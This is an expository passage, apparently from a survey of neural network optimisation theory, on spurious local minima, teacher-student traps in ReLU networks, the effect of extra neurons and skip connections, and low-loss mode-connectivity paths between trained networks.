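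Kam and colleagues trained networks with 128 neurons on 39 tasks, with k from 2 to 6 and three random starts each, for a total of 585 runs. All 510 runs on tasks that the network could not represent failed to fit even the training data. Of the 75 runs on representable tasks, 74 succeeded. With longer training and a cap on the size of the gradient, the network also learned the task from the one failed run, from every start. An ordinary ReLU network with 256 neurons fitted the training data for all 39 tasks.

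The width of 128 was far above the upper dimension, which was at most 7. The two-layer recipe uses only linear algebra and also works with complex weights. Every run therefore had a path to the best representable function along which the loss never increased, and training nearly always reached that function. The limit came from what the network could represent, which also depended on how the inputs were encoded. When Kam and colleagues let training adjust the encoding too, 38 of the 39 tasks became learnable at every degree, and only ab could not be learned.

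### Random starts and high ground

Bad valleys somewhere in weight space matter less if random starts tend to lie above them. Venturi and colleagues prove a result of this kind for squared error, a single output and positively homogeneous activation functions. These are functions for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, as with the ReLU and the leaky ReLU. Draw each neuron's input weights and bias together, uniformly from the unit sphere. Then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a non-increasing path from the start to a loss within λ of the lowest that any function could achieve, as long as the width is at least of order

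(1/λ) log(1/(λδ))

The path is the last stage of the two-layer recipe, which moves only the output weights. With enough random neurons, some weighted sum of them comes close to the target. If the target is regular enough, the remaining excess loss falls almost in proportion to 1/m.

The constant in this bound must depend on the target, because multiplying the target by 10 multiplies the excess loss by 100 at the same width. If the distribution is chosen after the width, the constant can therefore be too large for the bound to be useful, which is why the result is compatible with the bad distributions above.

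The bound also concerns a path that training both layers may not follow. If the single ReLU neuron with targets 1 and −3 starts with input weights (0.6, 0.8) and output weight 1, its loss is 7.3, well above the ridge at 5, so the start is not trapped. Moving the output weight alone from 1 to −1.8 lowers the loss steadily to 3.38.

Gradient flow on all three weights ends in the valley. The first input weight grows, because the output on the first example is too small, and the second shrinks, because the output on the second example is too large. The output weight also shrinks at first, but gradient flow keeps u² − w₁² − w₂² at its starting value of 0, so u never falls below w₁, which is at least 0.6. The second input weight does reach zero. From then on the neuron outputs zero on the second example, and the loss settles at 4.5.

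Freezing the hidden weights would avoid this outcome, but Venturi and colleagues note that training only the output layer generally does worse in practice than training the whole network.

### ReLU and leaky ReLU on separable data

The neuron in this example got stuck on the flat side of the ReLU. The leaky ReLU has a slope α > 0 on that side, so its neurons don't get stuck at zero output. Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues compare the two on a simple classification problem in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017). Each input x has length at most 1 and a label y of 1 or −1, and some vector w* satisfies y(w*·x) ≥ 1 for every example, so a flat boundary separates the two classes. The error is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero once the output f(x) has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The network has 2k neurons,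 half with output weight v and half with −v. These weights stay fixed while SGD trains the input weights on one example at a time.

With the leaky ReLU, every point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. Suppose the input weights of all neurons with positive output weight move in the direction of w*, and those of the others move in the opposite direction. On an example with a positive label, the first group's sums rise and the second group's fall, and on an example with a negative label the reverse happens. Because the activation's slope is always at least α, which is positive, these changes move the output towards the correct label on every example. So wherever the loss is above zero, it falls in this direction.

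Brutzkus and colleagues then bound the number of steps. Each update that changes the weights increases their alignment with the helpful direction by at least a fixed amount, so after t updates the alignment has grown at least in proportion to t. The length of the weight vector grows only like √t. Alignment can't exceed length by more than a constant factor, so the updates must stop. With suitably scaled starting weights, they stop after at most

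‖w*‖²/α² + O(‖w*‖²/min(η, √η))

updates, where η is the step size. The width does not appear in the bound, so in this setting all four claims, from existence to feasible time, hold at every width. In a test with 3,000 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5, networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons all reached a global minimum, and all classified new images well. Why training favours solutions that do well on new images is a separate matter.

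No similar result holds for the ReLU. The first term of the bound grows without limit as α shrinks to zero, and Brutzkus and colleagues prove that with the ReLU every separable data set has a local minimum with a loss of at least 1/2. At such a point, every neuron outputs zero on at least half of the examples, so each of these has a loss of 1. The network classifies the rest with enough margin that their loss is zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and no small change to the weights makes a neuron active on the examples with a loss of 1.

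Whether SGD falls into such a trap depends on the width and the random start. Brutzkus and colleagues analyze the case where the examples are at right angles to one another and all have the label 1. SGD fails exactly when some example initially activates no neuron with a positive output weight. For 1,000 examples, their thresholds imply that a network with 14 neurons fails with probability at least 99%, and a network with 36 succeeds with probability at least 99%. A leaky ReLU network succeeds on the same data with two neurons.

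The comparison assumes that a linear classifier can separate the data and that training keeps the output weights fixed. The leaky ReLU's advantage does not extend to the general case.

### Local minima for almost every activation function

In *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018), Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie prove that even a slight bend in the activation function creates spurious local minima on most data. Their result for ReLU-like functions, including the leaky ReLU, assumes two layers, at least two hidden neurons and squared error. It applies whenever no affine function (a linear function plus a constant) fits the data exactly.

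The local minima come from the straight pieces of the activation function. Suppose the examples are x = −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1, and the network has three ReLU neurons with biases. Two of them compute x + 2 and 2 − x, each with output weight 1/6. The third also computes x + 2, but has output weight zero. All three neurons are active on all three examples, and the network outputs 2/3 on each, which is the best straight-line fit and has a loss of 2/9. A small enough change to the weights leaves every neuron active on every example, so the network's outputs on the examples still lie on a straight line and the loss can't fall. The point is therefore a local minimum, although the same network could fit the data exactly with other weights.

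Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, extend this construction to any depth, to almost any sensible error function and to the population loss. They require at least two neurons in every hidden layer and activation functions that are continuous, non-polynomial and linear on some interval. The local minimum is easy to construct, but proving that it is always spurious is harder and requires the universal approximation theorem.

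With squared error and a single hidden layer, universal approximation guarantees that these local minima are not global. One neuron working in its straight interval can compute the best affine fit, which leaves another neuron free. If adding a small positive or negative multiple of the free neuron's output never lowered the loss, whatever its input weights, then the average product of the remaining error and any neuron's output would be zero. Sums of neurons can approximate the remaining error as closely as one likes, so the average of its square would also be zero. The affine fit would then be perfect, which is the one case the theorem excludes.

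A leaky ReLU network with 10 inputs, 100 neurons and biases on both layers has 1,201 weights, and Christof and Kowalczyk show that its spurious minima include a set of dimension at least 1,190. With the ReLU, which also has a constant piece, the dimension is at least 1,200, and the loss on that set equals that of the best constant output.

Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no straight pieces, but networks that use them can still have spurious local minima. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) disproved a classical theorem that for decades had appeared to rule out such minima in two-layer sigmoid networks with at least N neurons. The proof requires only that the activation function has a continuous, nonzero second derivative on some interval, however short, which is true of the sigmoid, tanh,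 softplus and Swish. For almost every set of inputs with enough examples, some targets then give the loss a spurious local minimum. This holds at any depth and width, provided the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. For inputs with 10 features, 116 examples are enough.

Ding and colleagues first tried to prove the opposite. They showed that strictly increasing activation functions give no spurious minima with one or two examples, but the proof failed at three, which led them to the counterexample.

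Their general result doesn't show how often such minima occur, because the targets it constructs make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible targets, and slightly different targets might not produce the minimum. A second theorem covers a set of targets with positive volume, but only for two-layer sigmoid networks with one input and at least five examples. Local minima also occur in less contrived settings. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2018) finds them even in the teacher–student setting.

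### Why these minima need not be valleys

By the N-neuron theorem, every spurious local minimum of the training loss at widths of N or more has a path out along which the loss never increases. In the example with three neurons and three training examples, the third neuron has output weight zero, so lowering its bias from 2 to 0 leaves the network's output unchanged. That neuron then computes max(0, x). Moving the three output weights in a straight line to −1/2, 1/2 and 2 steadily lowers the loss from 2/9 to 0, because the network ends up computing −x + 2max(0, x), which is |x|.

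Gradient descent that starts at this minimum stays there, but a wide network is unlikely to start in such a place at random. If a neuron's weight and bias are independent draws from the same symmetric distribution, its fold falls outside the interval from −1 to 1 half the time, so all m folds fall outside it with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Training can still push folds out of the interval, and the existence theorems do not establish how often that happens.

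The same distinction explains the error in the classical sigmoid theorem. According to Sun and colleagues, its proof showed that after an arbitrarily small nudge from any point, a strictly decreasing path leads to a global minimum. This doesn't imply the theorem's claim that there are no spurious local minima. Sun and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron, one example and the loss (1 − vφ(w))², where φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8. At v = w = 1 the output is zero and the loss is 1. Since φ is never positive and v stays positive under small changes, the output can't rise above zero, so this is a local minimum. But moving w to 1.01 raises the loss only very slightly, and lowering v far below zero then brings the loss steadily down to 0.

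## Traps in ReLU networks and what extra neurons do to them

Venturi and colleagues chose their worst-case distributions to produce valleys, so those valleys are weak evidence about ordinary data. The teacher–student setting is a fairer test. A student network is trained to copy a teacher network's outputs on inputs from a standard distribution. If the student is at least as wide as the teacher, it can represent the target exactly, so any loss left after training comes from a failure of training.

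The usual version has two-layer ReLU networks without biases, and every output weight is 1. For a teacher with k neurons and a student with m neurons, the population loss is

L = ½ E[(Σ max(0, wᵢ·x) − Σ max(0, vⱼ·x))²]

Here E is the average over inputs x whose d entries are independent standard Gaussians. The teacher's weight vectors v₁ to vₖ usually have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. The average product of two ReLU neurons whose weight vectors w and v meet at an angle θ is

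‖w‖ ‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

The loss is therefore an explicit function of lengths and angles, and a computer can follow its gradient without drawing any examples.

### Two neurons

With two neurons in each network, there are no traps. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider two teacher neurons at an angle of at most 90°. They show that every point with zero gradient where neither student neuron is zero is either a perfect solution or a saddle point with a downward direction. They also prove that gradient flow reaches a perfect solution from all starting points except a set of zero volume.

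When the weights are small, the student neurons barely affect each other, and each turns towards the direction that correlates best with the teacher's output. That direction bisects the angle between the two teacher neurons, so both student neurons grow along it until they come close to a saddle point. For teacher neurons at right angles, the loss at the saddle point is about 0.089, compared with 0.66 for a network that outputs zero. The student neurons then separate, each turning towards a different teacher neuron.

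Leaving the saddle takes slightly longer when the input has more dimensions. Li and colleagues show that the time grows like half the logarithm of the input dimension d for small starts that satisfy some sign and balance conditions. A Gaussian start meets these conditions with constant probability. Multiplying d by 100 adds about 2.3 units of time, in units where the neurons approach their length at the saddle like 1 − e^(−t).

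### Traps from six neurons upwards

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent on students with the same width as the teacher, from 1,000 random starts for each width up to 20. They found no spurious minima with up to five neurons. With six, three runs stopped at a loss of about 0.025. The share of runs that got trapped rose to 34.6% at 10 neurons and 94% at 20.

A numerical run can't prove that a trap exists, because the computed gradient at its end is tiny but not exactly zero. Safran and Shamir close this gap with a Taylor expansion. Suppose that at the final point the gradient is at most ε, the curvature is at least λ in every direction, and the third derivative is at most B nearby. Then moving a distance t in any direction changes the loss by at least

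−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

If ε is small enough, this is positive at some small distance r. The loss on the whole sphere of radius r is then higher than at its centre, so the point of lowest loss inside the sphere is a local minimum. A bound on how fast the loss can change shows that this minimum is not a perfect solution. Safran and Shamir checked the inequalities in exact arithmetic for every matched width from 6 to 20. The minima also exist in any higher input dimension and, if that dimension is large enough, for nearly all randomly drawn teachers.

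In coordinates where teacher neuron j computes max(0, xⱼ), the student's weights at the six-neuron minimum are as follows.

| Student neuron | Weight on x₁ | Weight on its own input | Weight on each remaining input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.602 | (x₁ is its own input) | 0.225 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.308 | 0.987 | −0.050 |

Neurons 2 to 6 nearly match their teacher neurons, but all five lean towards teacher neuron 1. Neuron 1 points away from teacher neuron 1.

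Splitting the ReLU into two parts, max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2, explains this arrangement. A flipped neuron computes max(0, −z) = |z|/2 − z/2, so it gets the absolute-value part right and the linear part wrong. Other neurons can supply the missing linear function by tilting their weights towards x₁. The student's weights on x₁ add up to −0.602 + 5 × 0.308 = 0.938, close to the teacher's total of 1, and its weights on every other input add up to 1.01. To turn around, the flipped neuron would have to shrink to zero or rotate through a direction perpendicular to its teacher neuron, and either way it would lose the absolute-value part it already gets right.

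The student at this minimum still approximates the teacher well. Its mean squared error is about 2.5% of the variance of the teacher's output, and the error averages about 1% of that variance for trapped runs with 20 neurons.

### Overlaps and families of minima

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape of high-dimensional*, networks, classify these minima by the number of flipped neurons. Since the loss depends only on lengths and angles, they replace the weights with overlaps:

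Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ / d,  Rᵢⱼ = wᵢ·vⱼ / d

Q records how the student neurons relate to one another, and R how they relate to the teacher's. Dividing by d suits their convention, in which each neuron's weight vector has length of order √d. Under gradient flow on the weights, Q and R follow differential equations that involve no other variables. With 17 neurons in each network, R has 289 entries and Q has 153 distinct entries, which makes 442 numbers whatever the input dimension. By comparison, a student with 784 inputs has 13,328 weights. SGD on a fresh example at each step follows the same equations if the step size shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows.

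At a local minimum Q and R stop changing, which gives a system of 442 equations. Huang and colleagues simplify the system with a symmetry they saw in simulations. The student neurons form two groups, flipped and aligned. Within a group, every neuron has the same overlap with its own teacher neuron and the same overlap with each of the others in that group. The overlaps between groups are also uniform. This symmetry leaves 11 unknowns when the widths match. The solutions fall into families, one for each number of flipped neurons, and each family has its own loss. Simulated runs almost always stop at one of these losses. The six-neuron minimum above has exactly this pattern, with one flipped neuron.

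In every family, the aligned neurons compensate for the flipped ones by changing direction and length until the gradient is zero. Each additional flipped neuron needs more compensation, and beyond some number the arrangement becomes unstable. Runs with a leaky ReLU of slope 0.01 also produced flipped neurons, but a few runs with the error function, an S-shaped activation function, produced none. A possible reason is that max(0, −z) and max(0, z) share the part |z|/2, whereas reversing the sign of the error function's input only reverses the sign of its output, so a flipped neuron would reproduce no part of the correct output.

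### Splitting a neuron

If the student has one more neuron than the teacher, any minimum of the narrower student has a copy in the wider one, because we can split a neuron w into two neurons αw and (1 − α)w, for α between 0 and 1, without changing the function. The gradient is still zero at the copy. In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) ask whether the copy is still a minimum.

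Adding a small vector to one half and subtracting it from the other raises the student's output near the original neuron's fold and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Two ReLU neurons with inputs a and b together compute max(0, a) + max(0, b), which equals max(0, a + b) when a and b have the same sign and exceeds it when they don't. For the two halves, the signs differ only in a thin strip along the fold. If the output there was too low on average, where the average may weight some parts of the fold more than others, the loss falls and the copy is a saddle point.

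Safran and colleagues prove that at least one neuron passes this test at every spurious minimum where the student is no wider than the teacher and its weight vectors' lengths sum to at most k. They could not prove that every minimum meets the length condition, so for each k from 6 to 100 they ran gradient descent from 500 ordinary random starts and 100 starts with very long weights. Every minimum they found met the condition, and splitting any of its neurons turned it into a saddle point.

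The theorem covers only copies of the narrower student's minima. A wider student can also have minima that are not copies, and Safran and Shamir had already found one in one of 1,000 runs with 8 teacher neurons and 9 student neurons. At that minimum, two student neurons point away from the eighth teacher neuron in different directions, so they cannot be the halves of a split neuron.

Extra width also changes the loss near the perfect solutions. When the widths match, the loss near each solution is strongly convex, like the bottom of a bowl, and gradient descent from close by converges. Safran and colleagues prove that with even one extra neuron, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a solution with no idle neurons. They also prove that a weaker condition, which theorists often use to prove fast convergence, fails there. Training can still converge, but the standard ways of proving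 it no longer apply.

### One or two spare neurons

The experiments show a large benefit from very few extra neurons. These are the shares of runs that Safran and Shamir verified as trapped, out of 1,000 starts for each entry:

| Teacher neurons | Student of equal width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | None |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | None |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | None |
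| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | None |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | Not run |

One extra neuron helps less as the teacher grows. For the 17-neuron teacher, Huang and colleagues ran the overlap equations from 10,000 random starts for each student width and sorted the end points by the number of flipped neurons.

| End point | 17 student neurons | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero loss | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
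| 1 flipped neuron | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 flipped | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 flipped | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 flipped | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
| Anything else | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

A single spare neuron eliminates the family with one flipped neuron, which fits the splitting theorem. Huang and colleagues added an inactive neuron to a student at a spurious minimum and nudged the weights at random. The student moved away, whereas a student without the spare neuron returned to the minimum. Families with two or more flipped neurons still exist at width 18. Huang and colleagues describe them as new arrangements to which the extra neuron contributes, so splitting a neuron of the narrower student cannot produce them.

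The trend is more certain than the exact percentages. Other counts in the same paper give success rates of 57.50% and 64.18% for 18 neurons and 77.50% for 19. Even the highest figure for 18 neurons conflicts with the paper's remark that nearly all runs with one extra neuron reach zero loss. Training the output weights as well gave success rates of 13.24%, 67.91% and 99.48% for the three widths, so the traps at equal width are not caused by fixing the output weights at 1.

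For 19 neurons, the table shows that 36 of 10,000 runs were trapped. Safran and Shamir found no trapped runs in 1,000 at the same widths, where three or four would be expected at this rate. Two spare neurons made failure rare in these experiments but did not eliminate it.

### A trap at every width

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* that, for some teachers, widening the student does not remove every trap. They checked the proof with the proof checker Lean. Their teacher has two inputs and three neurons of length 1, at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. For every student with three or more neurons, the loss has a spurious local minimum at which all the student's output weights are positive.

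The proof first finds the minimum for three student neurons, using a refinement of Safran and Shamir's computer-assisted method. It then applies the splitting test, which here has the opposite outcome. Along the fold of the third student neuron, the student's output is too high on average. Pulling two halves of that neuron apart would raise the output there further and so increase the loss. The neuron can therefore be split into any number of copies in the same direction, and the result is still a local minimum. One such neuron is enough for the proof. In the experiments with right-angled teachers, splitting any neuron led to a saddle point, so there was no such neuron.

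At width three the minimum is strict, meaning every other nearby function has higher loss, so no non-increasing path leads out of it. At larger widths it is flat, because weight can move from one copy to another without changing the function. With six or more student neurons, a non-increasing path leads from it to a perfect solution, but gradient flow does not take that path. Along it, much as in the two-layer recipe, the copies merge, three of the idle neurons turn to the teacher's directions, and then the old neurons shrink while the new ones grow.

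Extra neurons in such a student are largely redundant. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that for networks with two inputs, at any point where the gradient is zero and the output weights are positive, the student's neurons point in at most twice as many directions as the teacher has neurons. If a student with 1,000 neurons stops at such a point when trained on this three-neuron teacher, its neurons point in at most six directions.

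### What a linear skip connection changes

A skip connection is a route that bypasses the hidden layer. In its simplest form it adds a linear function b·x to the output, with b learned along with the other weights. The identity behind the flipped neurons shows why this could help:

max(0, −z) + z = max(0, z)

With a skip connection, a flipped neuron is part of a perfect solution, and the other neurons need not lean to compensate for it.

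For the plain network, Zimmermann and colleagues write the loss as a sum of two terms. One is the loss the two networks would have if every neuron computed |z|/2, and the other is

⅛ ‖Σ wᵢ − Σ vⱼ‖²

which measures the mismatch between their linear parts. At the six-neuron minimum this second term is only about 0.0005 of the total of 0.025. Nearly all the loss is the price of leaning. A skip connection can remove the linear mismatch for any setting of the other weights, so only the |z|/2 term matters, and that term is the same for a neuron and its flipped version.

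Zimmermann and colleagues then prove that the remaining landscape has no traps for teachers with positive output weights and weight vectors that lie in a plane. The input can have any number of dimensions. If the student has a skip connection and is at least as wide as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss. This result covers the teacher with the trap at every width.

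The proof treats each neuron in the plane as a line through the origin, since its sign no longer matters. At a spurious minimum, no two student neurons could share a line, because turning them apart would lower the loss. Every gap between neighbouring student lines would also have to contain a teacher line. A student wider than the teacher has more gaps than the teacher has lines, so the minimum can't exist. When the widths are equal, the lines could alternate, but the proof then finds a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so this isn't a minimum either.

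Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the planar condition is unnecessary. If they are right, the result would cover the right-angled teachers with 6 to 20 neurons, whose weight vectors do not lie in a plane. Like other landscape theorems, this one does not prove that gradient descent converges.

At width three, gradient flow converges to the strict minimum if it starts close enough, so a random start has some chance of failing. The theorem doesn't give the probability of failure at any width. Widening the student cannot guarantee success from every start for every teacher, although it improved the odds for the 17-neuron teacher. This is consistent with convergence theorems for infinitely wide networks, which assume that the neurons cover every direction at the start.

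## Low-loss paths between separately trained networks

Training the same network twice from different random starts gives two very different sets of weights that usually perform about equally well. In 2018 two teams independently found continuous paths of low loss between such pairs, now called mode connectivity. These paths suggest that the two sets of weights don't lie in separate deep pits. The finding is weaker than the connected sublevel sets that Nguyen proved for very wide layers, because each path joins one particular pair of networks and the loss may rise a little along the way.

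### Two ways to find a path

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, train the path itself. Let A and B be the weights of the two trained networks, and let C be a third set of weights that can move. The three sets define a curve from A to B:

(1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)C + t²B, for t from 0 to 1

At each training step, the method picks a random t, computes the gradient of the loss for the network at that point on the curve, and adjusts C to lower the loss. A and B stay fixed. The same method works for a path made of two straight segments that meet at C.

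The table gives the highest training loss on each path, where the loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights. VGG-16 and the two ResNets are image classifiers, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| Network and data | Trained networks | Straight line | Curve | Two segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
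| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 | 0.200 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 | 0.109 |

Halfway along the straight line between the two trained networks, VGG-16 misclassifies 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which is no better than guessing. Along the curve, its test error never exceeds 7.01%, the error of the worse network. Test error can still rise along a path with low training loss, though. On a two-segment path between two Wide ResNets, it climbs from under 5% to 10.4% while the training loss barely changes.

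In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues adapted a method from molecular physics. It places a few points on the straight line between A and B and moves each downhill, but only at right angles to the path, so that the points can't slide towards the ends. It keeps the points evenly spaced and adds new ones wherever the loss between neighbours is too high. Finding one path takes about as much computation as training one network.

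They trained ten networks of each type. Nine paths are enough to link all ten, and they also give an upper bound on the barrier between each of the 45 pairs, because the highest loss on a series of joined paths is the highest loss on any one of them. The paths had low loss but were not perfectly flat. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the highest training loss on the paths averaged 0.032, against 0.016 for the trained networks and 2.3 for an untrained one. The largest relative rise was eightfold, from 0.010 to 0.081, for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, where an untrained network has a loss of 4.6. In every case, at least half of the training run had passed before the training loss fell below the highest loss on the path.

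*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) cites another 2026 paper as reporting that the code released by Garipov's team contains an error and that its procedure does not always produce a valid low-loss path. Draxler and colleagues also found low-loss paths using a different method, so the main finding does not depend on that code. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) later joined many trained networks through low-loss regions of several dimensions, so the connections are wider than single curves.

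### Different weights, same function

Some paths must exist because many weight settings compute the same function. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, together with their outgoing weights, changes nothing in the output, so a layer of m neurons has m! equivalent orderings. For a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ of them. In ReLU networks, rescaling a neuron's input weights against its output weights also leaves the function unchanged. (Rescaling also gives rise to quantities that gradient flow conserves.)

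Of these two symmetries, only rescaling is continuous, so it traces out a path of constant loss. Reordered copies of a solution may be isolated from one another.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) show in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that one spare neuron is enough to connect the copies. They start with a network that has just enough neurons to fit the data perfectly and only one way to do so, up to reordering the neurons. With r neurons in one hidden layer, its perfect solutions are r! isolated points. If an idle neuron is added, it can trade places with any other neuron, as in Nguyen's N + 1 argument. It copies that neuron's input weights and gradually takes over its output weight, which leaves the old neuron idle and free to move to the vacated position. Repeating these moves produces any ordering at constant loss. In a deep network, one spare neuron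 per hidden layer is enough. Draxler and colleagues had already used this argument to explain why barriers between small networks disappear when a neuron is added.

These moves keep the loss constant, like the level stretch of the two-layer recipe, so gradient flow does not make them. Şimşek and colleagues also prove that, for smooth activation functions, two neurons that start out different never become identical in finite time under gradient flow. On the path above, the two neurons become identical when they share the output weight equally.

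### Counting solutions and traps

Şimşek and colleagues also count the flat pieces in the set of perfect solutions and compare them with the pieces where the gradient is zero because the network reproduces a narrower one. Their formulas assume a smooth activation function without a rescaling symmetry, which excludes the ReLU.

If a problem needs four neurons and the student network has five, the perfect solutions form 360 flat pieces. Each bad minimum of a three-neuron network, of which there may be several, also reappears in the student as 150 pieces where the gradient is zero. When the student has 45 neurons, each bad three-neuron minimum produces fewer than three zero-gradient pieces per million pieces of perfect solutions.

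Their experiments follow the same pattern. From 50 random starts with a four-neuron teacher, students with five neurons found a perfect solution only some of the time, while students with 45 neurons always did. This doesn't prove that the number of pieces is the reason, because many pieces need not attract a large share of the random starts.

### When the function determines the weights

Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if the input and all hidden layers of a ReLU network have width at least two, its weight space contains a region of positive volume where the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. The function can therefore vary in as many independent ways as there are weights, including biases, minus the number of hidden neurons. For a network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and one output,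 this is 1,201 − 100 = 1,101.

For weights in that region, the settings that compute the same function fall into separate pieces, one for each ordering of the neurons. Because no path from one piece to another can keep the function fixed, a low-loss path has to pass through other functions that fit the data about as well.

Having no removable neurons is not enough to guarantee this rigidity. Grillo and Montúfar also construct a region of positive volume where no neuron can go and yet the weights can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, explain two sources of this extra freedom in networks with two hidden layers:

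- If every second-layer neuron outputs zero all along a first-layer neuron's fold, the fold is hidden and may be able to move.
- The second layer receives only non-negative inputs, so a neuron there with non-negative weights and bias never switches off and computes a linear function. Such neurons can compensate for a flipped neuron in the same layer, as the linear skip connection does in the work of Zimmermann and colleagues.

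Exact symmetries explain only part of mode connectivity, because two trained networks usually compute different functions. In Draxler and colleagues' experiments with ResNets and DenseNets, a second network misclassified at most 70% of the test images that the first got wrong. Garipov and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of 50 networks along one path gave a test error of 21.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.0% for averaging only the two end networks. A full explanation must therefore also show how the function can change along a path while the loss stays low.

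### Networks that can lose half their neurons

Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, build a low-loss path between separately trained networks using a property they call dropout stability. A two-layer network is ε-dropout stable if one can remove at least half of its hidden neurons and multiply the outputs of the rest by a common factor without raising the loss by more than ε. The network need not have been trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training.

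Suppose that A and B are two-layer networks with this property. The path goes as follows.

1. Move A's output weights in a straight line to those of its halved version. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it never exceeds A's loss plus ε.
2. Half of the neurons are now idle. Give them the input weights of the neurons that B's halved version keeps. The output does not change.
3. Move the output weights in a straight line from A's halved network to B's. By convexity, the loss never exceeds the larger of the two halved losses.
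4. A's neurons are now idle, so there is room to move B's neurons to the positions they occupy in B, using the same moves as above.
5. Give the remaining idle neurons B's input weights, then move the output weights in a straight line to B's. The loss stays at or below B's loss plus ε.

The loss along the whole path is therefore at most ε above that of the worse network. Unlike Baturin's proof, this result assumes that the trained networks have spare capacity, which can be checked by removing neurons.

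In deeper networks the loss isn't convex in the lower weights, so the definition requires a halved version at each depth, and the construction works from the top down. Once half of each upper layer is idle, the idle neurons can hold a second copy of the upper part of the network, which takes input only from the neurons that the halved version keeps in the layer below. Shifting the output weights from the original to the copy again follows a straight line, and it makes the other half of the lower layer unnecessary. The number of segments in the path grows in proportion to the depth.

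On MNIST, convolutional networks with three layers of 32 filters were fairly dropout stable even though they were trained without dropout. For VGG-11 networks trained with dropout on CIFAR-10, a related path kept the training loss fairly low, while on the straight line between two networks the loss rose to 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%.

### Why SGD produces spare capacity

Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove that SGD makes wide two-layer networks dropout stable. They assume that the network's output is the average of its neurons' contributions, the error is squared, SGD uses each example once, and the activation function is smooth and bounded, like the sigmoid. When such a network is very wide, its neurons behave almost like independent draws from a single distribution that evolves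 during training, so averaging over half of them gives nearly the same output.

If M neurons remain, the loss changes by an amount of order √(log M / M), plus a term that vanishes as the step size shrinks. A path of seven segments then joins two SGD solutions of width m, and the loss along it rises by an amount of order √(log m / m), plus a similar step-size term. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 neurons cuts the width term by about 45%, whatever the number of inputs. Baturin's bound shrinks far more slowly with width when there are many inputs, but it holds for every pair of near-optimal networks within its restrictions, however they were found.

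The constant in front of Shevchenko and Mondelli's bound grows like e^(KT³), where T is the number of steps times the step size and K is a constant, so the guarantee weakens quickly with longer training. They prove a similar result for deeper networks, but only with the first and last layers frozen.

Practical networks are often not wide enough to be dropout stable. *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, by Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli, replaces dropout stability with a weaker condition. It allows a small new network to be trained on the outputs of the remaining neurons, using the removed neurons' places in the layers above, whereas dropout stability only allows the remaining neurons to be rescaled. The loss along the path then depends on how low a loss these small networks can reach.

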